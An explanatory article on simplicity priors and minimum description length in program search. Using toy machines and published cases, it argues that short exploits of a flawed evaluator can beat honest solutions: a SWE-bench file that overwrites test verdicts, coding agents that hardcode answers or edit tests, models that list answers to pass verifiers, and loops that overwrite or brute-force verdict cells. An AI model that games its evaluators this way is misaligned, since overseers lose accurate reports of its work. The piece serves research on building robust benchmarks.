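# Simplicity priors in program search and why a description-length penalty can favour exploits of the evaluator

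## What is a simplicity prior over programs?

A program search generates candidate programs, runs each one, scores the results and keeps the best. Genetic programming generates candidates by mutating and recombining programs, while other searches enumerate them or, more recently, ask a language model for them. Many of these searches prefer shorter programs. The theory behind this preference treats a program's length as a measure of how implausible the program is before testing. In practice, the preference also weeds out programs that merely store the answers to the tests.

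A simplicity prior can backfire, though, because the software that scores the programs has flaws. An exploit is a program that gets a high score through such a flaw without doing the task, and it may be shorter than any program that does the task. When this happens depends on how length is defined and what the search weighs length against.

### The parts of a program search

*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) describes an older program search that is small enough to understand in full. A neural network generates candidate programs in BF, a language with eight one-character commands. Two commands move a pointer along a memory tape, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, two handle input and output, and a pair of square brackets makes loops. An interpreter runs each candidate and serves as the search's virtual machine,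 a term that can also mean a simulated computer.

Most tasks come with 16 tests, each an input with its correct output. Scoring code measures how far the program's output is from the correct output on each test and adds up the distances. A program that runs past 5,000 steps gets a negative reward. A queue holds the ten best programs so far, and the network repeatedly trains on them and produces new candidates.

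The evaluator is everything that turns a run into a score: the tests, the reference answers, the measuring code, and the place where the results are stored. The designer wants an intended solution, meaning a program that computes the right output on every input, but the evaluator covers only the tested inputs. On the task "shift-left", all 25 runs of the queue method found a program that passed every test, but none of the 25 succeeded on the larger set of held-out inputs. Designers therefore need something besides the tests to tell good programs from bad, and the usual candidate is program length.

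### Description length and the prior

The description length of a program p, written L(p), is the number of bits needed to write p in a fixed language. The theory also requires the language to be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. This lets the machine detect where a program ends without a separator. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that codes without this property can make a sequence of messages ambiguous.

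A simplicity prior is a weighting of programs, fixed before any test, that falls as description length rises. The standard choice is

w(p) = 2^(−L(p)),

so that each extra bit halves the weight. The prefix-free condition is what allows these weights to serve as probabilities. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove it with a picture. Read a program such as 101 as the start of a binary fraction, 0.101…, and mark off every number between 0 and 1 that begins that way. The marked interval has width 2^(−3), or one eighth. If neither of two programs begins the other, their intervals do not overlap, and intervals that do not overlap inside a stretch of length one cannot have widths that add up to more than one. This is Kraft's inequality. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which make exactly one. Drop the condition and allow every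 string of bits, and the two strings of one bit already weigh one between them, the four strings of two bits weigh one again, and the total grows without limit.

In the programming language BF, for example, the eight commands and an end marker make nine symbols. Each symbol takes log2 9, or about 3.17, bits, so a program of n commands takes about 3.17 × (n + 1) bits. There are 8^n such programs, each with a weight of 9^(−(n+1)), and their weights sum to one over all n. A program of eleven commands takes about 38 bits and has a weight of 9^(−12), or about one in 282 billion, which is also the chance of producing it by drawing symbols at random.

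Since the weights sum to at most one, and a program of k bits or fewer has a weight of at least 2^(−k), there can be at most 2^k such programs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this limit as the key consequence of the definition. Few short programs exist, so one that fits many tests probably doesn't do so by luck. The Occam bound formalizes this reasoning as a guarantee for new inputs from the same source.

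Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its most general form in 1964. He took a universal machine, one that can run any computable procedure, and weighted a string of data x by all the programs that produce it:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−L(p)) over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another already in it. A string gets a high weight if a short program produces it, or if many programs do. M is a definition and no recipe. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, recalls that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, so practical methods work with narrower languages in which one can compute the lengths.

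### The two-part objective

Grünwald opens with three sequences, each 10,000 bits long. One repeats 0001 two and a half thousand times, and a one-line loop prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly the shortest program for it is a print command followed by the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a program can shorten it, but only to some fraction of its length. Most data also lie somewhere between the extremes, with a pattern and some exceptions. The minimum-description-length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for both. Applied to programs, it asks for the p that minimises

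L(p) + L(D|p),

where D stands for the expected outputs and L(D|p) for the bits needed to correct the program's errors. Someone who holds p and the test inputs can reconstruct every expected output from a list of the places where p goes wrong and the right value for each.

The sum looks like an arbitrary compromise until one takes logarithms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program after the tests is

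P(p|D) = 2^(−L(p)) × P(D|p) / P(D),

and the negative logarithm to base 2 of the right-hand side is

L(p) − log2 P(D|p) + log2 P(D).

The last term is the same for every program. The middle term is the code length L(D|p), because the best code for data of known probability spends −log2 of that probability on them. So the program with the smallest two-part total is the most probable program under the simplicity prior. If a program must match every test exactly, P(D|p) is either one or zero, and the rule shrinks to "take the shortest program that passes", the version that Yang and colleagues analyse. (The most probable program may still hold only a small share of the total probability. Solomonoff's sum keeps all of them in play, whereas a search that returns one program does not.)

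An invented example shows the penalty working as intended. Suppose a language uses 4 bits to encode an instruction and 8 bits to store a number. Ten tests each pair a number x between 0 and 255 with the remainder when 3x + 7 is divided by 256. One program applies the rule directly: it reads x, multiplies by 3, adds 7, prints the result and stops. Its five instructions and two stored numbers take 36 bits. Another program is a lookup table, which stores the expected answers and returns them. Its ten pairs take 16 bits each, and the instructions for finding the right entry take perhaps 20 more, making 180 bits in total. Both programs pass all ten tests, so the test results give no reason to prefer either. The prior favours the rule by 2^144 to one, or about 2 followed by 43 zeros, and each further test lengthens only the table, by 16 bits.

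If one of the ten expected answers is a misprint, the rule fails that test. Encoding the correction takes about 15 bits, to specify the number of errors, which test is wrong, and the recorded value. This raises the rule's total to 51 bits, still far below the table's. The two-part objective therefore favours the rule despite the failed test, while a search that required a perfect score would reject it. With too few tests, the objective favours stored answers instead. For a single test, a program that prints one stored number takes 16 bits, 20 fewer than the rule.

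The formula takes D as given. In a program search, the second term counts only the errors the evaluator reports, so it would be zero for a program that caused the evaluator to report none, whatever that program computed.

### Length depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the invented language gained a single instruction for "3x + 7", the rule would shrink from 36 bits to 16. In BF, which has no multiplication, the same rule needs loops that add step by step.

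The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect the length of the shortest program. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every set of data, the shortest program in A and the shortest program in B differ in length by at most c bits. This is because anyone who has a program in B can run it in A by putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it, which adds at most roughly the length of the interpreter. *Meaningful Information* builds this into its definition of a shortest description, which has one part that names a machine and another that gives a program for that machine. Changing the machine then adds a fixed overhead for the name.

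A fixed overhead hardly matters for a long sequence of data, but it can outweigh all other differences between short programs. An interpreter may well take thousands of bits, while the rule and the lookup table differed by only 144, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the rule wins in every language. Grünwald draws the same conclusion for small samples, where the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Yang and colleagues prove, however, that if a general language lengthens each rule of a specialised one by at most a constant factor, the error guarantee on inputs from the training distribution worsens by at most that factor. But this guarantee concerns only error rates. The shortest consistent program may differ between the two languages, and the two programs may disagree on every input outside that distribution.

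The behaviour of the virtual machine matters as much as the list of commands. In the BF interpreter of Abolafia and colleagues, the read command writes a zero once the input has run out, and many of the programs they found use this to clear memory. Their eleven-character program for reversing a list depends on it. The program reads the list to the end, then steps back to the left, printing as it goes. At the first cell, another step left does nothing, and another read writes a zero there, which ends the loop. If the interpreter left the cell unchanged when the input ran out, the same program would print the first element forever. Both quirks are harmless here, and the program is correct. But using them adds no bits to L(p), so a search for short programs will tend to find programs that rely on such quirks.

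### The penalty in working systems

A description-length penalty is a term in the search objective that charges a program for its length. Genetic programming has its own version, parsimony pressure, which practitioners use largely to stop programs from growing. Abolafia and colleagues used a bonus instead. To the score from the tests they added

1 − (program length) / (maximum length),

though only in the runs where programs could vary in length. Their main comparison fixed every program at 100 characters, with the surplus filled by commands that do nothing. If the maximum is 100, each deleted character earns 0.01, on a scale where test scores run from about −1 to 1. That is an exchange rate set by hand, and a generous one. An empty program scores zero on the tests and collects the full bonus of one, which puts it roughly level with a perfect program of maximum length. (Running time has a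 cut-off but no price, unlike in a cost function due to Leonid Levin.) The bonus did produce short, readable programs. It did not make all of them correct: on inspection some still overfitted, among them one for a task named "cascade" that works only on lists of up to six items.

*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) stays closer to the theory. It tackles the ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the transformation and applies it to a new grid. A candidate program pairs a pattern for the input grid with one for the output grid. Its length is the number of bits needed to specify how many symbols the patterns contain, which patterns of that size they are, and their constants and variables. The second term counts the bits needed to specify whatever the patterns leave open, with log2 10 (about 3.3) bits for each cell whose colour is unexplained.

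Ferré then departs from the formula by multiplying the second term by 100, because the three examples represent a much larger set of valid pairs and the plain sum can stop the search too early. Dividing the whole objective by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the multiplier is equivalent to counting each bit of program as a hundredth of a bit, and the prior falls as 2^(−L/100). Without the multiplier, the system lost 6 of a sample of 71 puzzles, while a multiplier of 10 did as well as 100.

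On 400 public evaluation puzzles, the system found 69 programs that fitted all the examples, and 57 of them also gave the right answer on the test grids. That is a good rate of generalisation from three examples, though the system solved only 7% of the contest's private puzzles, against 55.5% for the leading entry of 2024. Ferré examined 21 training puzzles where a program fitted the examples but failed the test, and found that the main cause was contrived expressions that made up for a wrong reading of the grid. He says the MDL principle should have penalised these heavily, and suspects that the fault lies in how he measures the length of expressions and in the multiplier. The multiplier is a plausible cause because it gives each bit of program little weight.

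A penalty can also be too strong. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, train a neural network to explain a pair of observations, a before and an after, by a program that turns one into the other. The program is a sequence of symbols, and the network learns what the symbols do as well as how to combine them. To choose the number of steps k, the system minimises

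λ^k × (reconstruction error after k steps),

so an extra step has to cut the error by more than a factor of λ to be worth taking. In a grid world where an object moves up, down, left or right, and with 36 symbols available, the baseline system's programs carried over to new starting positions in 97.6% of cases, even for combinations of moves absent from training. With λ at 1.2 the figure fell to 16%. The programs had become too short, with single symbols standing for whole bundles of moves.

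The same dependence on language appears in a system that learns its own language. The penalty counts steps but ignores what each symbol means, so the easiest way to shorten a program is to pack more meaning into each symbol. Baek and colleagues got programs of about the true length with λ at 1.0 and at 0.8. By their formula, a λ of 1.0 applies no penalty for length, and a λ of 0.8 rewards longer programs.

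Even a well-calibrated description-length penalty doesn't measure whether a program does what the designer meant. Yang and colleagues make this point about language models that write out a long calculation step by step. The result of an intermediate step stays visible in the text and may happen to equal the final answer throughout training. Copying that result is then a shorter rule than computing the answer and fits all the training data, but it fails as soon as the surrounding text changes.

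## When is an exploit shorter than a solution?

An evaluator scores only what it records, and it doesn't record what the designer wanted the program to compute, so a program can get full marks without computing it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. They consider a benchmark's outcomes valid only if the evaluation is positive exactly when the agent has succeeded at the task. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in this respect. On SWE-Lancer, a set of software tasks, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

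The programs at the top of a search's ranking include intended solutions, lookup tables and exploits. If all of them pass every test, a search with a description-length penalty picks the shortest.

### The length comparison

In an example with invented figures, the shortest intended solution to a task is 120 bits long. A lookup table needs 40 bits of instructions and another 8 for each test it stores. An exploit that alters the record of every result takes 32 bits, however many tests there are.

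| Program | Length in bits | With 20 tests | With 200 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended solution | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Lookup table | 40 + 8n | 200 | 1,640 |
| Exploit | 32 | 32 | 32 |

With 20 tests, the prior favours the solution over the table by 2^80 to one, as the designer hoped. But it also favours the exploit over the solution by 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) to one. Adding tests lengthens the table but not the solution or the exploit, so at 200 tests the exploit is still 88 bits shorter than the solution.

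The exploit can fail some tests and still have a lower total than the solution. Suppose it fails five of the 200 tests. The two-part objective then adds the length of a list of the failed tests and their right answers, which is about 79 bits at 8 bits an answer. This raises the exploit's total to 111 bits, still below the solution's. A sixth failure would raise it to about 124 bits, above the solution's.

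The figure of 8 bits per test holds only if the answers have no pattern a table could use. If nearly all the answers are the same, a table can store just the exceptions. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that must accept any string of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s, and reject all others. Of the 31 strings of up to four bits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a program that accepts only those two makes no mistakes on these strings, and it may be shorter than the general rule. With a limit of 20 bits, there are over two million strings, but a table covering all of them still needs only ten entries because only ten strings qualify.

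A flawed evaluator can also fail the intended solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous because either the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or some tests broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in four of these nine and in one of the other 145. The sample of ambiguous problems is small, but the difference is in the direction the two-part objective would predict. Each test that wrongly fails the intended solution adds the length of a correction to that solution's total, while a program that stores the expected answers needs no correction.

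### What the Occam bound guarantees

The formal case for preferring short programs is the Occam bound, which Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, trace to work by Blumer and others in 1987. Suppose the tests are independent draws from one source, and a program of length L passes all n of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

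where the error is the program's failure rate on new tests from the same source.

Yang and colleagues give a short proof. A program with a true failure rate of p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p is above the bound for a program of length L, this probability is less than δ × 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−L) sum to at most one over all programs in the language, so the probability that any program both passes all the tests and exceeds its bound is at most δ. This holds however the search chose its program, even if it looked at the tests while choosing, as long as the language was fixed beforehand.

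With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.086 for the 120-bit solution and about 0.025 for the 32-bit exploit. The lookup table has grown to 8,040 bits, and its bound is 5.6, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed one. More tests don't help the table, because each one adds 8 bits to its length and so keeps the bound above 5.5.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a theorem of this kind as coming surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. There is also practical support from PolyGen, a program synthesiser built by Ji and colleagues that meets the conditions of the 1987 theory. On one task, finding the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers, PolyGen needed 10 examples to reach a correct program, while an earlier system without the guarantee needed 393. In this setting the examples are correct and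 the program cannot tamper with them.

The theorem is correct, but it gives the exploit a better guarantee than the solution only if an "error" is a failure recorded by the evaluator. Yang and colleagues define an error as a disagreement with the target rule, though their proof works for any definition of failure that gives each program a fixed chance of failing a randomly drawn test. When recorded failures count as errors, the bound correctly predicts that the evaluator will fail the exploit on at most about 2.5% of fresh tests, and the real figure is probably zero. If an error is instead a wrong output, the theorem does not apply to the exploit, because it assumes a program with no errors on the tests, and the exploit may have produced a thousand wrong outputs that the evaluator recorded as right.

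A looser version of the bound covers programs that fail some tests. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives it by sharing out the permitted risk δ among the programs in proportion to their prior weights. With the weights 2^(−L), it reads

error ≤ (recorded failure rate) + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

On the same 1,000 tests, an exploit that fails 2% gets a bound of 0.13, while a solution that passes them all gets 0.21. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states the result for every prior and every data distribution, and also uses it as a rule for selecting the program with the smallest bound, with δ set to one over the number of tests. This rule would select the exploit over the solution because the exploit's bound is smaller.

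The older theory of Occam learning draws the line between learning and memorising by length. As Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, put it, a length-based Occam algorithm must return a hypothesis that fits all m examples and is no longer than

m^α × s^β, with α below one,

where s is the length of the target. A table of patternless answers grows in proportion to m and eventually breaks this limit. An exploit of fixed length that is shorter than the target meets it with ease, so the condition that excludes memorisation lets the exploit through.

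The proof multiplies the chances of passing each test, so it assumes that the tests are independent and that the exploit passes each one by itself. A program that alters every result as it comes in meets the second assumption, but one that damages the evaluator during the first test and passes the rest as a consequence does not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports a case in which an evolved program deleted the files that held the target outputs. A thousand passes after such an event count as one observation, and with n = 1 the bound for a 32-bit program is about 25, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect the program to keep passing, though it may well do so.

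### Why held-out tests miss the exploit

Programmers usually check for memorisation with held-out tests, which are not used in the search. A lookup table fails these tests, apart from lucky guesses, because it has no entries for the new inputs, but a program that exploits the scoring still passes if the same evaluator scores the new tests and still has the flaw.

Adding tests does not stop an exploit that overwrites their results. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs, then runs a test suite on the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line file that passes almost all of the benchmark's tasks by overwriting the reported outcome of every test. The file's length does not depend on the number of tests or tasks. If the maintainers added a thousand secret tests and ran them in the same way, the same file would overwrite those results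 too.

Held-out tests caught the cruder cheating in EvilGenie. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the unambiguous problems, no program with hardcoded answers passed all the withheld tests. In three cases, though, the tests covered the possible inputs so poorly that Anthropic's Claude Code passed them all with a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general.

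The same set-up also exposes programs that open the file of visible tests and read the answers from it. This exploit is general because one file-reading routine works for any number of tests. It fails the withheld tests only because Gabor and colleagues store them in a separate file. If they had added the new cases and answers to the original file, the program would have read those too.

Yang and colleagues studied a related blind spot in a controlled experiment with six shortcuts, including copying an intermediate result. They trained small networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and planted a cue in the written-out calculation that always agreed with the answer during training. On examples from the same source as the training data, the networks that could read the whole calculation always scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers broke the link between cue and answer, accuracy fell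 to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and most of the wrong answers followed the cue. Held-out examples from the original source could not have revealed this, because the cue was right on those too. The experiment is only an analogy for exploits of the evaluator, because the flaw was in the data and not the scoring, and the researchers did not measure the description length of what the networks had learned.

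A better-designed test can separate rules from lists of answers without any new data. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked language models for a rule that explains why some toy trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and the original checker accepted these lists because they gave every train the right label. The researchers then renamed all the trains and cars and reran the same answers. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails. However, both tests produce the score in the same way, so a program that overwrote the checker's verdict would pass both.

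### The program that does nothing

An exploit can be as short as a program that does nothing. In BF, this program is just the end marker, which takes about 3 bits. It scores well when the evaluator counts missing output as success, or when the right action happens to be no action.

Zhu and colleagues found a clear case of an exploit shorter than a solution in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with users. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o that could look up bookings and read the ticket rules passed 35%.

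A program that passes 38% of tests need not win under a description-length penalty. Suppose a 4-bit program that does nothing passes that share of tests in the invented example. Correcting its failures takes about 6 bits per test on average, so its total exceeds the solution's 120 bits at around 20 tests. More tests don't protect against this exploit if the total penalty for failures doesn't grow with them, as in the objective Abolafia and colleagues used.

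Automated program repair starts from a faulty program and edits it, so its equivalent of doing nothing is deleting code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the repair system GenProg handled a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They found that the overwhelming majority of accepted patches were incorrect and amounted to a single edit that removed functionality. Brevity may not be the cause, since deletion is also one of the easiest edits for a search to find by chance.

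A program that always gives the same answer can be short, because it needs little code beyond the answer itself. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question. It reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which automatically scores language models' responses.

Because the empty program is so simple, running it is an easy way to check an evaluator. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyses production records for a benchmark of agent tasks, and these include runs with an empty solution and runs with the reference solution. If the empty solution passes, either the evaluator is faulty or the task required nothing. Longer exploits may still work even if the empty solution fails. For example, the nine-line file for SWE-bench works only if it is present, so a run with an empty solution would not reveal it.

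### When the solution is shorter

The argument requires a flaw that the program can reach. Without one, only intended solutions and lookup tables can get the top score, and with enough varied tests the prior removes the tables. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that flaws can run out. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to find flaws in a benchmark and prove them with a working exploit. An extended version, which alternates attacks with patches, cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. Two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. However, this means only that BenchJack had stopped finding exploits, and a stronger search might find more.

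A flaw in the evaluator may take too many bits to exploit. For example, an exploit that has to contain a random 128-bit password is longer than a 120-bit solution. This protection disappears if the program can read the password from memory, because the exploit then needs only the address. It also weakens as tasks grow, because an exploit containing the password is still short compared with a 5,000-bit solution.

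Finally, if the task is simple enough, the solution may be shorter than the exploit. In a language with 4-bit instructions, a program that reads its input, prints it and stops takes 12 bits. The prior favours this program over a 32-bit exploit by 2^20 to one, or about a million to one. The solution for the rule 3x + 7 took 36 bits in the same language, so the exploit is only 4 bits shorter, and a small change to the instruction set could make the solution shorter instead.

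If only length mattered, exploits would become more common as tasks got harder. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 40 answers in the ten easier levels were lists of trains that passed the original checker, compared with 458 in the ten harder levels. This fits the pattern but does not show that length was responsible, because the models were not searching for the shortest answer, and a model that cannot find the rule may give a list even when the list is longer than the rule.

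Whether the exploit is shorter also depends on how many tasks a single program must pass. If a search looks for a separate fix for each bug in SWE-bench, an honest fix of a line or two is shorter than the nine-line exploit. But if one program must pass the whole benchmark, the exploit only has to be shorter than all the fixes combined.

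## Why can a general exploit cost less than a specific hack?

The last example assumed that the exploit took 32 bits regardless of the number of tests. Writing out such an exploit for a small computer shows where a figure like this can come from, and why a program that defeats every test can be shorter than one that defeats only two. A specific hack is an exploit that needs separate information for each test it defeats. A general exploit uses one mechanism to defeat every test, so its length does not grow with the number of tests.

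### A toy machine

The machine and all its figures are invented. It has 65,536 memory cells, so an address takes 16 bits. The program is stored separately and can't be changed during a run. Each instruction takes 8 bits, plus another 16 if it includes a memory address. A register outside the memory holds a single number, which starts at zero and can serve as an address.

The evaluator gives the program n tests in one run. Each test has a verdict cell somewhere in memory, and the cells are in no particular order. Every cell starts at "fail", and the evaluator's code changes it to "pass" when the program gives the right answer. After a fixed number of steps, the evaluator ends the run and reads the n cells. The flaw is that the program can write to those cells too.

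A specific hack needs a separate instruction for every test, such as "write 'pass' to cell 41,207". Each one takes 24 bits, 8 for the instruction and 16 for the address. The general exploit takes 32 bits however many tests there are. It is a loop of three 8-bit instructions, plus 8 bits for the distance of the jump: write "pass" to the cell whose address is in the register, add one to the register, and jump back. The loop covers the whole memory, including the verdict cells, in 196,608 steps, and it has no exit, so it repeats until the run ends.

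The table compares these two with the lookup table and the intended solution from the earlier example. All lengths are in bits.

| Tests | Specific hack | Lookup table | General exploit | Intended solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 32 | 120 |
| 2 | 48 | 56 | 32 | 120 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 240 | 120 | 32 | 120 |
| 20 | 480 | 200 | 32 | 120 |

With a single test, the specific hack is the shortest program. With two or more, the shortest is the general exploit, which is a loop. Beyond ten tests, the solution is shorter than both the lookup table and the specific hack, but still longer than the loop. A designer who considered only the lookup table and the specific hack would therefore wrongly conclude that a dozen varied tests make the simplicity prior safe.

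The specific hack does even worse under the two-part objective, which allows a program to fail a test but adds the length of the correction to the total. With 20 tests and 8-bit answers, correcting one failure takes about 17 bits and forcing a pass takes 24, so failing the test gives a shorter total description. Specific hacks are therefore mainly a risk in searches that require a perfect score or penalise failures heavily.

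### Changing the machine

Suppose addresses take 32 bits instead of 16. The specific hack now takes 40 bits per test, while the general exploit's loop stays at 32 bits because it doesn't contain an address. The general exploit is therefore shorter even for a single test. It takes much longer to run, since there are now about 4.3 billion cells to cover, but the prior depends only on length.

If the designer removes the instruction that writes to the address in the register, the general exploit disappears, because every write must then name its cell and overwriting the whole memory would take 65,536 instructions, or about 1.6 million bits. This works only because the program is stored separately from the data. Otherwise, a loop could change the address inside its own write instruction and get the same effect. Removing the instruction also hurts legitimate programs. One that sorts a list would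 have to name every cell the list might occupy, and might well exceed the 120 bits allowed for the solution.

Whether an exploit is general depends on the evaluator as much as on the program, and where the evaluator stores its verdicts also matters. If it keeps a single verdict cell for all the tests, one 24-bit write defeats every test, so the specific hack becomes general.

### Information about each target

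A cleverer encoding could shorten the specific hack, but only by a limited amount. There are about 2^259 ways to choose 20 cells out of 65,536, and at most 2^k programs have k bits or fewer. In any language, therefore, most of these choices need a program of nearly 259 bits or more, which is still more than twice the length of the solution. The loop needs no bits to specify a choice of cells because it covers every cell.

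The loop is short because it overwrites every cell, so it doesn't have to specify which ones hold verdicts. A version that wrote only to the verdict cells would need their addresses, which would make it as long as the specific hack, unless the addresses followed a pattern. If the verdict cells are exactly 100 apart, a loop that moves in steps of 100 can overwrite them all and leave most of the memory alone, and its length doesn't depend on the number of tests either.

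Players of the programming game Core War face a similar choice. They write programs called warriors, which start at random positions in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to crash each other. A warrior that "bombs" writes crash instructions throughout the memory without locating its opponent, while one that "scans" searches for its opponent before attacking. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. When the search targeted one opponent at a time, the resulting warriors together beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-designed ones, but any single warrior beat only about 28%. When each new warrior had to face all its predecessors, later ones became more general, as measured by their results against human-designed warriors that the search had not used.

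This supports the idea that having more targets favours general methods, but only by analogy. The search did not penalise length, and crashing an opponent is the point of the game rather than a way of cheating the evaluator.

### Programs that search for a flaw

A program can be general without containing the trick that it ends up using. Suppose that each cell of the toy machine has its own secret 20-bit key, and that a write with the wrong key does nothing. The specific hack has to include the key as well as the address, so it grows to 44 bits per test, or 880 bits for 20 tests. A general exploit can try every key on every cell. This takes a loop inside a loop:

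- write with the current key (8 bits)
- move to the next key (8 bits)
- jump back until the keys run out (16 bits)
- move to the next cell (8 bits)
- jump back to the start (16 bits)

The total length is 56 bits, less than half the length of the solution. The program takes a long time to run because it makes about 69 billion attempts. With 128-bit keys it would hardly be longer, but no computer could finish the search. That running time is what protects the verdicts, and a prior that counts only length ignores it.

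Security researchers use searches like this, called fuzzing, on real software. A tool generates random inputs, and the researcher watches for misbehaviour. secret.club's *Earn $200K by fuzzing for a weekend* (2022) describes how a programmer targeted rBPF, the virtual machine that runs programs on the Solana blockchain. rBPF can run a program with either an interpreter or a compiler, and in theory the program behaves the same under both. Any program that behaves differently therefore points to a flaw, and nobody has to know beforehand what kind. The instructions for such a search are short partly because the fuzzing tools already exist, and a program that had to include them would be far longer.

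Some searches also penalise running time. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs* describes one that learns to count the 1s in a 100-bit input from three examples. It ranks candidate programs by length plus log2 of running time. Under this ranking, searching for a single k-bit trick has no advantage over writing it into the program, because trying all 2^k possibilities adds k bits for time, and writing the trick down adds k bits for length. Searching regains its advantage when there are several targets. Twenty different 20-bit keys take 400 bits to write down, but trying every key on twenty known cells takes about 21 million attempts, which adds only about 24 bits.

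*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training does not favour neural networks that run a search of their own, because searching takes too much computation and any saving in complexity is too small to make up for it. If the same were true of program searches, they would not produce programs of this kind. But the paper allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where there is no shortcut for the search to compete with, and random keys are such a domain. The argument is also strongest where computation is scarce, so it applies only weakly to a program search with a generous step limit.

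### When a trick becomes an instruction

Some program searches extend their own language as they go. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves a set of tasks, looks for pieces that the programs share, and adds some of them to a library as new functions. It chooses the additions that minimise the combined length of the library and all the programs rewritten to use it. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, it built a library of around 20 operations. A typical program for sorting a list then took five function calls, compared with 32 in the original language, where a brute-force search would have needed more than 10^72 years to find it.

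A general exploit would be a natural addition to such a library. On the toy machine, the loop takes 32 bits each time a program contains it. As a new instruction, it would take 32 bits once for the definition and 8 bits for each use. This saves space from the second task onward, when the total is 48 bits instead of 64. After that, every new task has an 8-bit program that passes all its tests, and no solution with more than one instruction can be that short. Much less of a specific hack can be shared, because the addresses change from task to task.

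*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual measure of a library function's value as its size multiplied by the number of programs that use it. If the three-instruction loop appeared in the programs for 100 tasks, it would score 300. An honest ten-instruction routine that appeared in 20 programs would score 200. The measure doesn't account for whether a function does anything the designer wanted.

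The same paper reports two experiments in which 60 people built geometric patterns and could save any intermediate pattern for reuse. The patterns they saved were better suited to later tasks than existing algorithms could explain, because those algorithms use only tasks already solved. Such an algorithm would keep an exploit in its library even after someone had repaired the evaluator, for as long as the old programs stayed in its records.

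All of this is conjecture when applied to exploits. Such exploits could hardly arise in DreamCoder, because its programs are written in a functional language with no instruction for overwriting the evaluator's verdict.

### Weird machines and the cost of set-up

On the toy machine, ordinary instructions can reach the verdict cells. On a better-protected machine, an exploit would have to use a bug and might need a lot of preparation first.

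Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* offers a theory of what exploiting software involves. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a limited set of states, and writes software that imitates it on a general-purpose computer. A bug can put the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing in the design. The software's routines keep running, but on data they were not written for. Each further input then acts as an instruction to an unplanned computer, which Dullien and others call a "weird machine". An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the software's security guarantees. The attacker has to bring the software into a suitable ordinary state (the set-up), trigger the bug, and then program the weird machine through further inputs.

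An attacker using a weird machine doesn't have to supply the code behind its instructions. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, trace how attackers learned to take advantage of this. In the classic attack, the input contained the attacker's own machine code. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer showed that the target's standard library already contained enough code for an attack, and others later chained together many fragments of existing code. A description-length penalty would count the data that control the borrowed code but not the code itself, which belongs to the virtual machine.

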